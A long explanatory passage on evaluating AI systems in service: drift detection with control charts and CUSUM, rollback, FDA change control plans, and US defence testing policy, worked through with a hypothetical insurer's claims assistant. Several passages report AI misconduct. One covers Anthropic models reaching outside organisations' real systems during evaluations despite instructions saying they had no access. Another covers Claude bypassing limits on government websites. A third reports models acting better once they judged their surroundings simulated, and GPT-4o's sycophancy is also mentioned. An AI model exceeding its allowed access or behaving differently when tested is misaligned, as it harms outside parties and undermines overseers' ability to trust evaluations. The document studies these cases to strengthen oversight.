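Anthropic decided to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its production systems. A rough calculation shows how large a fault this could catch. Suppose the company sends 500 known cases through the live service, which normally fails 10% of them, and that wrong routing causes an extra failure in half of the cases it affects. If 0.8% of the cases were wrongly routed, there would be about two extra failures, which nobody would notice because the total normally varies by six or seven from one run to the next. If 16% were wrongly routed, the roughly 40 extra failures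 would be obvious. To find the fault while it was still small, the company would have to send the same cases to each group of servers and compare the results.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, uses the idea to check other companies that host its open-weight models. Its K2 Vendor Verifier sends a set of requests to each host and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. Without this comparison, a customer could blame the model for a fault in the host's software.

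Known cases must also pass through exactly the system that customers use. When Anthropic investigated the Claude Code faults of 2026, two unrelated experiments made one fault hard to reproduce, even on public versions of the program. The experiments were a test of message queues that ran only inside the company and a change in how the program displayed the model's reasoning. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality from an instruction to write less, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one of them.

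### Harm and consent

Any live experiment gives some people the version that turns out to be worse. It should start only if nobody has good reason to believe that one version is much better, and the team at NYU Langone stopped randomising when that condition no longer held. The insurer can further reduce the risk to customers by having a handler check every decision the new version makes in the first stage, but the experiment then measures the assistant together with unusually careful supervision.

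Hospitals and clinics have handled consent in different ways. At NYU Langone, the ethics board and the team agreed that such tests would normally count as quality improvement, which did not need the board's review. In the first Penda study, an ethics committee approved the work and decided that the clinics' general consent form was enough. About 78% of eligible visits came from patients who had agreed to that form, and these patients could withdraw their data until 15 days after the study ended. In the later trial, patients gave written consent before the consultation. The insurer's customers never signed up for research, so the insurer would at least have to tell them that it compares versions and give them a quick way to reach a person.

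Running a system in shadow can create a duty to act on what it detects. In the first Penda study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the control group. The hidden tool had raised several red alerts about the heart and lungs, which might have prevented the death if the clinician had seen and followed them. An infant also died in the group with the tool, after red alerts that may not have been visible because of early software problems. The study withheld alerts from half of the clinicians because nobody knew at the start whether the alerts would help. But the researchers could have arranged in advance for a person to review the most serious hidden alerts immediately. That would have weakened the comparison slightly, which is acceptable when an alert might concern a dying patient.

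Planted cases mislead staff instead of customers. An employer can tell its staff that some cases are planted without saying which, as airports do. Staff will resent the tests less, and have less reason to spend their time looking for them, if the employer uses the results to find out where training is needed rather than to punish individuals.

Tests can also harm people who have no connection with the service. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained access to outside organisations' real systems during security evaluations. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's checks before release had not indicated that misbehaviour this serious was likely. An initial search of about 141,000 records missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic later searched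 about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by government agencies. The company judged that the cases it had found had minimal impact, and it notified the agencies. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that the company had also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

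The organisations in these incidents had not agreed to take part in a test. Instructing the model did not protect them, so the network itself has to block access, which works even when the model is mistaken. Cutting the connection makes the tests less realistic, though. When Anthropic rebuilt one of the incidents as a simulation, newer models took harmful actions much less often, but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Since that was true, Anthropic is cautious about using the result to predict their behaviour on the real internet.

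## Detecting change and deciding when to test again

A version of the claims assistant that did well at every stage of its release can still get worse six months later. Suppose the insurer's graders check 500 random claims a week and find 10 errors one week and 14 the next. If the manager ordered an investigation after every such rise, staff would spend most of their time on chance variation and would soon ignore the alarms. But thousands of customers could get wrong decisions while the manager waited for certainty.

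### Inputs, behaviour and outcomes

Drift is a change over time in the cases a system receives or in how it behaves. The insurer can look for change in the claims that arrive (inputs), in what the assistant does with a given claim (behaviour), and in whether the result is right (outcomes). Any of these can change while the other two stay the same.

| What changes | Example | What stays the same |
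|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Travel claims rise from 10% to 20% of the total in August | The assistant treats travel claims as before, and makes no more errors on them than on other claims |
| Behaviour | After an update, the assistant looks up every repair firm twice | The claims and the share of correct decisions |
| Outcomes | A new law entitles anyone without heating to help within a day, so many claims in the ordinary queue now belong in the urgent one | The claims and the assistant's decisions |

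Changes can also cancel each other out. If a better version enters service in the same month that claims get harder, the error rate may not change.

Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, use the standard machine learning terms virtual drift and real drift. Virtual drift is a change in the inputs that leaves the right answer for each input unchanged. Real drift is a change in the right answers, as with the new law. However, they cite earlier researchers who could not tell the two apart in practical applications.

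Inputs are the easiest to monitor, because software can count travel claims the same evening. Monitoring behaviour requires only the operational records. Measuring outcomes requires graders or months of waiting, so people are strongly tempted to monitor the inputs and assume the outcomes follow.

### A control chart for the error rate

Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to separate real changes from chance. The insurer plots each week's error rate and draws a limit above the baseline. The usual limit is three standard deviations ("three sigma") away. With a baseline error rate of *p* and *n* graded claims a week, it is

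*p* + 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a 2% baseline and 500 claims, this gives 2% + 3 × 0.63%, or about 3.9%. That is 19.4 errors, so the insurer investigates when graders find 20 or more. If nothing has changed, graders will still find that many about once in 320 weeks, or six years.

Keeping false alarms this rare slows detection. If the true error rate doubles to 4%, graders will find 20 errors in an average week, which is right at the limit. Each week therefore has only about a 53% chance of raising the alarm, and there is a 22% chance that two weeks pass without one. In each of those weeks, the assistant makes about 400 more errors than before.

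A week with no errors should also prompt a check. At a true error rate of 2%, it would happen about once in 24,000 weeks, so a grading fault is a much better explanation than good luck.

The chart also depends on the baseline, which the insurer knows only roughly. Ten errors in 500 test cases are compatible with a true error rate from about 1% to 3.6%. If the true rate was 3% all along, the chart would raise a false alarm about every eight weeks. Ten weeks of grades from early service would narrow the uncertainty to about 0.4 percentage points either way. But if those grades show a 3% error rate, then before adopting 3% as the new baseline, the insurer should ask whether it would have approved the assistant at that rate.

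### Adding up small excesses

A control chart judges each week alone, so it ignores a run of slightly bad weeks. The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, adds them up. The insurer expects 10 errors a week at the 2% baseline and would expect 15 at 3%. It picks a reference value between the two, say 12. Each week it adds the number of errors to a running total and subtracts 12. If the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero. If *xₜ* is the number of errors in week *t*, the total is

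*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ*₋₁ + *xₜ* − 12)

and the insurer investigates when it reaches 12.

Suppose graders find 15, 14, 17 and 16 errors in four successive weeks. None of these counts reaches the control chart's limit of 20, but the CUSUM's running total is 3, 5, 10 and then 14, which triggers an alarm in the fourth week.

The two methods can be compared by the average number of weeks before an alarm.

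| True error rate | Control chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 320 | 380 |
| 2.5% | 35 | 14 |
| 3% | 8 | 5 |
| 4% | 2 | 2 |

The CUSUM detects a lasting rise to 2.5% in about three months, compared with eight for the chart, and gives slightly fewer false alarms. It has no advantage in detecting a doubling, and a large enough jump can trigger the chart before the CUSUM has climbed far enough to signal. Both use the same 500 grades, so the insurer can run them together at almost no extra cost, though it will then get the false alarms of both.

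Neither method works well for serious errors. If the assistant makes four a week among 20,000 claims, a random weekly sample of 500 will contain one about every ten weeks. The insurer has to treat each confirmed case as a reason to investigate instead of waiting for a trend.

### Watching many measures at once

An overall error rate can hide a severe local problem. Suppose 5% of claims arrive on a partner's new form and the assistant's error rate on them jumps from 2% to 22%. The overall rate rises only to 3%, and the control chart takes about eight weeks to detect the change. A separate chart for that form would cover only about 25 graded claims a week, but if it raised the alarm at four or more errors in a week, it would have an 83% chance of doing so in the first week.

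That is a good reason to keep many charts, but each one adds false alarms. If the insurer tracked 40 independent kinds of error, each with a 2% baseline and the limit of 20 errors, it would get a false alarm about every eight or nine weeks instead of every six years. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of measures. Here it would raise each limit from 20 errors to 25, and the chance of catching a doubled error rate in a given week would fall from 53% to about 15%. It is more practical to stop the system only when one of a few important measures crosses its limit, and to use the other measures only to guide where graders look.

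Tools that monitor inputs make many such comparisons automatically. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested five of these tools on census records with 14 features, such as age and occupation. Each simulated day, each tool compared a new batch of records with a fixed reference set. For 30 days the batches came from the same data as the reference set, so every alarm was false.

The population stability index (PSI), which is common in banking, did worst. It sorts the reference values into bins, usually ten of equal size, and compares the shares. If *bᵢ* is the share of the reference data in bin *i* and *aᵢ* the share of the new batch, then

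PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × ln(*aᵢ*/*bᵢ*)

A common rule treats a PSI of 0.2 as a significant change, but the rate of false alarms at that threshold depends on batch size. The PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, on 29 days with batches of 100, on about 12 with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. This is partly because chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/*n* with ten equal bins, a large reference set and batches of size *n*. That average is 0.18 for a batch of 50 and 0.045 for one of 200.

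Maximum mean discrepancy raised almost no false alarms, but it also missed nearly every real change, including a shift of 20 years in people's ages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares one feature at a time, did best. The detailed tables don't support Singh's conclusion that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms. They list the same number with and without it, perhaps because the software was already applying the correction.

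### Normal variation in agents

An agent's steps vary from run to run, so the insurer has to know how much they normally vary before it can call a change drift. Richard and colleagues recommend running the system many times on the same task, with the model version, settings, tools and starting memory fixed, and recording the steps of each run. The insurer should compare the runs claim by claim, because an average can hide a few claims on which the decision is almost random.

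Once the insurer knows the normal range, it can monitor sequences of actions as well as decisions. Suppose the assistant used to check the repair firm before deciding in 90% of property claims, and now does so in 70%. The decisions may still look fine, because most firms are honest. Richard and colleagues mention the Jensen–Shannon divergence as one measure for such comparisons. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For this change it is about 0.05, whereas two samples of 500 claims from an unchanged assistant would differ by less than 0.001 on average.

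A change in the assistant's behaviour may be an improvement or a sensible response to new claims. To help find out, the insurer keeps a frozen copy of the assistant as it was at approval, including the model, settings and starting memory, and regularly replays a sample of new claims through it. Graders then judge the results from both the copy and the current assistant.

| Assistant in service | Frozen copy on the same claims | Likely explanation |
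|---|---|---|
| Worse than at approval | As good as at approval | The assistant has changed, for example through its notes |
| Worse than at approval | Equally worse | The claims or the right answers have changed |
| As good as at approval | Worse than at approval | The assistant has adapted to something the copy cannot handle |

In the first case, the insurer can look for the cause by changing only the notes. If claims from the repair firm with the inflated invoice stop going to investigation once the March note is removed, the note was causing the referrals. The comparison has the usual weaknesses of replay, and it roughly doubles the computing for the sampled claims. An insurer that rents its model also needs the developer to keep the old version available, since it can't preserve a model that runs on another company's servers.

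### Baselines that follow the system down

A fixed baseline becomes less suitable as the work changes, so some monitoring tools update it automatically. Richard and colleagues warn that an updated baseline can absorb a slow decline. Suppose the assistant's error rate rises by 0.05 percentage points a week, from 2% to 4.6% in a year, and the insurer compares each week with the average of the previous eight. That average trails the current rate by only about 0.2 points, far less than the three-sigma margin of about two points. The chance of an alarm therefore stays at around 1% a week while the error rate more than doubles. A CUSUM that kept the original baseline would probably raise an alarm within five months.

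Baselines that update are still useful for detecting sudden faults because they can account for seasonal changes. Richard and colleagues would use them for this purpose, alongside a validated fixed reference. The insurer could compare this week's figure with those from recent weeks to catch a broken data feed, and with the approved 2% to catch decline.

Small losses can also add up from one version to the next. If a developer accepts any update that is at most one percentage point worse than the previous version, ten updates could lower performance by ten points without breaking the rule. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this "bio-creep". In its simulations, performance regularly declined over successive updates under approval rules that did not limit the rate of wrong approvals. Rules that limited this rate controlled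 the problem and still approved most of the beneficial updates.

### From an alarm to a decision

The quickest response to an alarm is often to grade more claims. If the insurer checks another 500 and treats 15 or more errors as confirmation, it will dismiss about 92% of false alarms and confirm about 90% of real doublings in the error rate. This limit can be lower than 20 because the insurer applies it once, not every week for years, so there are fewer chances for a false alarm.

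The insurer can write re-evaluation triggers in advance, because what happens next should not depend on who is on duty or how busy the week is. Each trigger is a condition that, once met, requires new testing, a restriction or withdrawal. A reasonable set might look like this.

| Trigger | Immediate action | Evidence needed to return to normal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 errors in a week, or a CUSUM of 12 | Grade another 500 claims within two days | An error rate back near 2%, or a tested repair |
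| One confirmed serious error | Send similar claims to handlers | The cause, and a search of past records for more cases |
| A new form reaches 1% of claims | Have handlers check every claim on it | A test on that form |
| The developer changes the model | Keep the old version in service | Replay, shadow running and a staged release |
| The last full test is six months old | Stop enlarging the assistant's role, and withdraw it after another month | A new test on recent claims |

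*Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a US Defense Department toolkit for responsible AI (RAI), quotes a rule for variants of approved autonomous weapons. A variant needs a new senior review before formal development and another before fielding if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already reviewed. The toolkit also calls for conditions under which a system will be retired automatically.

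The last row in the table gives the evidence an expiry date. The other triggers work only if someone is measuring the right thing, but an expiry date prompts a new test even when monitoring has failed. The insurer can set the date from past experience. If the error rate has never changed by more than 0.2 percentage points a month, and the insurer can tolerate 3%, a result of 2% stays valid for about five months. An expiry date doesn't protect against sudden changes, so the insurer needs the other triggers too.

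Repeating the whole test after every change would be expensive, so Richard and colleagues suggest screening rules for deciding which evidence is still valid after a declared change. If the insurer adds a field to the claim form, it can retest just the claims that use that form. If it changes the wording of letters, it probably doesn't need to retest fraud detection. But a language model isn't neatly divided into separate parts, so a change meant to affect one behavior can affect others. Anthropic's instruction to write less, for example, also lowered Claude's score on one evaluation. A sensible compromise is to run a small general test after every change and a larger test of the parts most likely to be affected. Switching to a new model casts doubt on all the earlier results and justifies the full test.

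### Going back to an earlier version

Rollback means returning to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o within about a day. It can stop the harm before anyone understands the cause, but only if the new version caused the problem. If a change in the law has made the decisions wrong, the earlier version will make the same mistakes. Running the frozen copy on current claims can show whether a rollback would help.

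The assistant's notes make a rollback harder. If the insurer keeps them, it also keeps the false suspicion about the repair firm, but restoring last month's notes would lose the useful ones made since. Richard and colleagues describe an alternative, correcting the one item and tracing it through every summary, copy and action that relied on it. They also point out that harm continues until the correction reaches every copy, which matters in a fast military operation.

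Rolling back the assistant does not undo the letters it has sent or the payments it has made, so the insurer has to find the affected customers in the operational records and correct each case individually. The insurer also needs another way to sort claims if no version of the assistant is good enough. If handlers took five minutes to sort each claim by hand, 20,000 claims a week would take about 1,670 hours, the work of more than 40 full-time employees. If the insurer has let those people go, it cannot in practice withdraw the assistant, even when its triggers require it to.

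### Predetermined change control plans

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise most significant changes to a medical device. An AI model gets out of date as a hospital's patients change, but the manufacturer may have to apply again each time it retrains the model. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer describe future changes in its application, along with the tests each must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

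FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts.

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also covers how often updates will come, whether they are automatic, and whether they apply everywhere or only at certain hospitals.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It contains the criteria for success and any conditions that start retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or an observed drift.
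3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

The manufacturer has to keep its test data away from the people who develop the model. It compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified one, which guards against the gradual decline known as bio-creep. If a new version misses its criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should also state whether it will have a plan for rolling back an update.

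The FDA's hypothetical examples show which changes such a plan allows. In one, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects nearly as many unstable patients as the original did. A version that meets these conditions can go straight into use. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer may not advertise that ability without a new application, because the plan contained no tests for it. In another example, the manufacturer can extend a skin-lesion app to new smartphones whose cameras meet the specification, but not to heat-sensing cameras or to use by patients themselves.

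A device that departs from the plan would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and US law forbids selling such a device. The guidance is not binding, but the power to authorise plans comes from statute.

Fibresolve, a device with such a plan, reads chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses age, sex and lung capacity, and the software falls back on version 1 when those details are missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. Some of the team work for IMVARIA, which makes the device.

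The plan required evidence that version 2 was no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1. Version 2 found 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for version 1, and correctly cleared 88.0% of those without it, compared with 86.6%. The 95% interval for the difference in the share of cases found ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, so version 2 passed. This result supports the claim that the update did not make the device much worse, but not the claim that it improved the device. Version 1 found only 41% of cases, so a ten-point margin was generous, and a version that was really a few points worse might have passed.

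Those 300 patients came from studies and registries that collected cases between 2005 and 2018. Reusing their cases made the comparison between versions fair but could not show how either version performs on today's patients and scanners. A change control plan governs updates that the manufacturer chooses to make, so the manufacturer still has to monitor the device in use to learn whether conditions have changed.

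The current version of the guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), reissued in August 2025. For devices that use generative AI, the FDA (2026) has so far published only a discussion paper, which asked in August for views on monitoring and other topics. The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists.

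The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach in less detail. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider described the change in the original one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed that description must be. The European Commission has also proposed adding change control plans to the EU's medical device rules. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects that these plans would cover only changes the manufacturer can foresee, and that foreseeing them is often impossible for innovative AI. The FDA's plans have the same weakness. It would be worse for a claims assistant built on a general-purpose model, because the model's developer may replace it every few months without telling the insurer what will change.

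### How well alarms predict a real loss

Many monitoring systems are designed on the assumption that drift harms performance and that reacting to it helps. Vaquet and Hinder tested this with small models that learn continually from a stream of data. They generated 500 streams for each of four artificial tasks, with one abrupt change near the middle of each stream. Three kinds of model learned from the streams, and whenever one of three drift detectors raised an alarm, the model restarted from scratch.

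When the change was severe, detection clearly reduced errors. On the task with the mildest change, even a perfect detector did no better than letting the model keep learning, and models whose detector had found the change made more errors than models whose detector had missed it. More false alarms went with more errors in 26 of the 36 combinations of task, model and detector, and with fewer errors in only two. Each alarm made the model discard what it had learned, which often caused more errors than the drift did.

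These streams were short and artificial, with changes chosen to be harmful, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often drift matters in real work. Earlier research that Vaquet and Hinder cite found that errors rose only marginally after drift in the real datasets it examined. Retraining can also be the wrong response when accuracy has really fallen. If customers start to send blurrier photographs, the assistant will make more errors, but its way of judging them may still be the best available. The insurer should then ask for better photographs. It should therefore investigate when an alarm goes off rather than retrain automatically.

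Better detectors would react only to harmful changes. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use disagreement between models as a sign that performance is getting worse, so they do not have to wait for correct answers. The method worked well enough on standard benchmarks and a large set of hospital data that they propose it as an alert for high-stakes systems. The insurer could use an alert like this to choose which claims graders see first. It could not have detected the effect of the new heating law, because the law changed the right answers without changing the claims or the assistant's decisions.

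Nobody has established how large a change in an agent's behaviour should lead to new tests, a rollback or withdrawal, which Richard and colleagues call a primary unresolved issue. More data would help, but the right threshold also depends on how the harm from a missed change compares with the work created by a false alarm. Suppose an investigation takes 40 hours of staff time, and the service makes 400 ordinary errors a week that each take half an hour to correct. If the error rate doubles, staff spend an extra 200 hours a week on corrections, so catching the change one week sooner saves as much time as five false alarms use. The insurer still has to know how often such doublings happen, and a new service has no history from which to estimate this. There is also no agreed way to express harm such as a family waiting weeks for help in staff hours.

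Publishing the thresholds would let outsiders judge whether they are strict enough, but Richard and colleagues want to keep them from adversaries. Fraudsters who knew the insurer's limits could submit false claims just slowly enough to stay below them.

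## What must be shown before first use

An insurer that grades claims every week and can return to an earlier version within a day has good safeguards. But when a new version is late and nobody has finished testing it, a manager can use those safeguards as an excuse to approve it anyway, promising that monitoring will catch any problems. If that becomes normal, embedded evaluation becomes a reason to release untested systems, and customers end up testing them without knowing it.

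This is a serious objection because the promise requires no work on the day of release. The grading has to be done later, when people already depend on the system and withdrawing it is much harder than delaying it would have been.

Before release, the insurer can test whether its monitoring works. It could plant 20 wrong decisions among the shadow claims that graders are about to check, then count how many appear in the manager's weekly report. It could also practice switching back to the old version and time how long it takes. If half of the planted errors never reach the manager, the release has to wait, even if the assistant itself has performed well.

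### Turning evidence into conditions

The person deciding on a release can approve it with conditions, each covering something that a piece of evidence leaves open. The insurer's decision might look like this.

| Evidence | What it leaves open | Condition of release |
|---|---|---|
| 500 test cases with no serious errors | A serious error rate of up to 0.6% | The assistant gets 1% of claims, and graders check all of them |
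| A replay of 2,000 stored claims | Forms that none of those claims used | Handlers take every claim on an unfamiliar form |
| Four weeks of shadow running | How handlers and customers will respond | A handler confirms each decision for the first month |
| Two weeks of attempts by fraud investigators to trick it | Tricks they did not think of | The payment system refuses anything above $5,000 |
| All of the above, on one version with no stored notes | Later versions and accumulated notes | Approval ends after six months, or as soon as the model changes |

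The insurer must be able to enforce these conditions. An instruction to the assistant to stay below $5,000 is weak protection, because the assistant may misread it or a customer may talk it into an exception. A limit in the payment software still works in both cases. The handler's confirmation protects less than it appears to, since handlers in the earlier example caught only about 60% of the assistant's errors.

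Sometimes no condition on first use can make up for a missing test. If nobody has tested whether a customer can get the assistant to reveal another customer's medical records, using it for any share of claims, however small, is unacceptable. The insurer then has to run the test or cut off the assistant's access to those records.

### How much harm a small share allows

If the assistant makes no serious errors in *n* test cases, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its serious error rate at about 3/*n*. Multiplying this bound by the number of claims the assistant handles each week gives an upper bound on the expected number of serious errors per week.

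| Clean cases so far | Upper bound | 1% of claims | 10% of claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2 | 12 | 120 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

The original test could not rule out 120 serious errors a week. If the system handles only 1% of claims, that number falls to 1.2. At that share, graders need 15 weeks to check 3,000 live claims. If they find no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate falls to 0.1%.

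The insurer could move faster by increasing the share as the evidence grows. Let *N* be the number of claims a week and *E* the largest number of serious errors a week that it is prepared to risk. The share it can allow is then

*s* = *E* × *n*/(3*N*)

With *E* at 1.2, this gives a share of 1% after 500 clean cases and 6% after 3,000. If the insurer counts its test cases along with the live ones and adjusts the share every week, it grows by 40% a week and the assistant reaches full service after 14 weeks. By then graders will have checked about 55,000 claims, which takes more than 9,000 hours at ten minutes each. The count also restarts whenever the model changes, so a developer that replaced its model every three months would reset it just before the assistant reached full service.

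These figures are upper limits, and the insurer would stop long before reaching them if it noticed errors promptly. But suppose it takes three weeks for anyone to learn that a family has been waiting in the wrong queue. At a true rate of 0.6%, the assistant would make another four or so serious errors in that time at a 1% share, and about another 360 in full service. A small share therefore helps most when bad outcomes take a long time to discover.

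### Failures that service reveals too late

Giving the assistant only a small share of the work reduces the number of errors but not the size of each one. If it could delete policy records, a single mistake in its first week could destroy the records of every customer. Testers should look for irreversible failures like this in a sandbox, a closed copy of the system where deletions and payments have no real effect. Finding none there doesn't prove that the failure will never happen, so it is usually safest to remove the assistant's ability to delete records.

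Very rare failures are also unsuitable, because they take too long to appear in normal service. A fault that affects one claim in a million would appear about once a year at the insurer. To show that it was no more common than that, the insurer would need to process three million claims without seeing it, which would take almost three years of full service. Testers therefore have to create the rare conditions, for example by replaying a month of flood claims in a single afternoon. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing requires programmes to plan simulations of "infrequent and dangerous conditions". It also requires testers to validate the simulation, because a simulated flood contains only the problems that somebody thought to include.

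Failures that an adversary provokes do not have a stable rate, so a clean run does not limit how often they will happen later. A fraudster who finds a phrase that always gets a claim paid quickly will put it in every claim and may sell it to others. The insurer could have 3,000 clean cases on Monday and hundreds of fraudulent payments by Friday. A patient fraudster would wait until the assistant had passed its trial period and was handling every claim. So the insurer needs people to attack the assistant before release, with enough time to learn from their failed attempts. The same manual requires such tests, including data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and evasion, where an attacker designs inputs to fool it.

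### What the Pentagon's testing guidance asks for

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook for developmental testers recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Traditional test plans try a limited number of conditions and estimate what happens between them. This works for aircraft because their behavior mostly changes smoothly, and engineers know from physics where it will change abruptly, such as near the speed of sound. No theory predicts where a machine learning model's behavior will change abruptly. The model can therefore do well at the tested points but fail seriously between them, and the standard methods tend to make it look more predictable than it is. To find these failures, the guidebook recommends using each result to choose the next input, so that testers move towards whatever makes the model fail.

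Testers should also find out what the contractor trained the model to maximise. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical weapons detector. If the contract rewards only a high chance of detecting an attack, training will make the detector raise more and more false alarms, possibly until troops can't use it.

Some models perform well on average but occasionally fail badly. Designers can pair such a model with a simpler, more dependable system and a monitor that continuously selects which of the two to use. This is called runtime assurance. At the insurer, the dependable system would be a human handler. Testers also have to verify that the monitor detects bad cases in time, that switching over works, and that the backup can do the job. A handler who gets only the hardest 2% of claims may not be an adequate backup if those claims all arrive at once during a storm.

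Under a department directive, autonomous weapons must be reviewed before they are fielded. The review sensibly requires developers to show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour that appears once it is in use.

The guidebook also draws on an operational-test framework from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's work on AI. The framework recommends fielding in phases, beginning with selected users or limited capabilities, and setting performance thresholds that trigger intervention. It also calls for testing under realistic mission conditions from early in development. Phased fielding starts once a system is ready for deployment and doesn't replace these earlier tests.

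The operational-testing manual, which took effect in December 2024, turns some of this into rules. Testers must keep an independent set of test cases, both ordinary and unfamiliar, that the developers never see. The test strategy must include a plan for monitoring the system in service. Testers must also support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

Together, the two documents cover reasonably well what to show before first use, but neither covers language models in much depth. Guidance on buying software has gaps too. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took an invented AI programme through the planning documents that the department requires for software. They found that guidance on when to retrain a model and how to manage drift was weak or missing. Supplementary guidance filled some of the gaps, but a programme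 office would have to know where to look. Lugo and Davis studied only documents, so they cannot show how often these gaps cause real programmes to go wrong.

### The acceleration policy of 2026

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself. He directed the CDAO to arrange deliveries from AI companies so that the latest models can be deployed within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The department must be able to deploy each new model under this rule, but it doesn't have to use it. However, the CDAO must also report monthly on how fast its priority projects deploy AI, which gives officials a reason to use the models quickly. According to Kane and Chaudhry, a presidential memorandum in June went further and required deployment within a month.

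The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from statute. It cannot waive the federal law that requires operational testing before a major weapons programme moves into full-rate production. But a chatbot subscription is unlikely to count as such a programme, so for language models there may be few testing rules left to waive. Congress can also change the statutes, and Gledhill warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that a defence policy bill before Congress would roll back requirements to test whether products do what contractors promise.

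Hegseth wants speed mainly because he sees military AI as a race. He does not want troops to work with models that are months or years old, and he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which he called barriers in testing and other areas "operational risks". *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, has argued that the department has long used too little AI.

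Delaying a better system does harm, and testers sometimes ignore this. Suppose the insurer's current assistant makes ordinary errors on 3% of claims and a new version would make them on 2%. Each further week of testing then leads to 200 avoidable errors, and six months leads to 5,200. But the insurer has to test the new version to learn that it is better. If the stored cases, graders and software were already in place, it could do much of that testing within 30 days, with a replay on the first day and then four weeks of shadow running on 80,000 live claims. A 30-day limit can therefore work for replacing a model in an established use. For a new use, where nobody has yet collected cases or agreed on the right answers, it leaves time for little more than a demonstration.

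Parts of the strategy resemble embedded evaluation. Hegseth wants the department to measure success through continuous field experimentation, with feedback from operators within days and rapid updates. But the measures he asked for are speed of deployment, use of the systems and effect on the mission. The strategy does not require measuring error rates in the field. Use is a poor substitute for error rates, as OpenAI learned when users' approval helped a sycophantic version of GPT-4o through its review. Officers may keep using a tool because it is fast and writes fluently, but a fluent target description can still be wrong.

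### The criticism, and what has happened since

Kane and Chaudhry, writing in August 2026, consider the removal of many of the old barriers long overdue, but they criticize the department for speeding up deployment without building the means to evaluate what it deploys.

Kane and Chaudhry separate two checks that officials often discuss together. Security accreditation establishes whether a program would endanger the network that hosts it, while capability evaluation tests whether the program does what the vendor claims, under what conditions, and how it fails. Accreditation can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the developer has often replaced the version under review. Kane and Chaudhry would therefore give frequently updated models provisional accreditation and monitor them continuously. They would not relax capability evaluation, and would keep any model out of targeting work until tests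 against human analysts had shown it to be accurate. The distinction is useful because it identifies a large delay that the department can remove without losing information about errors.

Kane and Chaudhry's main evidence concerns Maven, the software that US forces use to find and prioritise targets. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Two years later, US forces used it with Anthropic's Claude to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications in that campaign were correct. The public record supports this claim about people outside the programme, but it cannot rule out a classified evaluation. The 2024 figure may also not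 describe the current system. If the Pentagon has newer results, however, it has not used them to answer the criticism in public.

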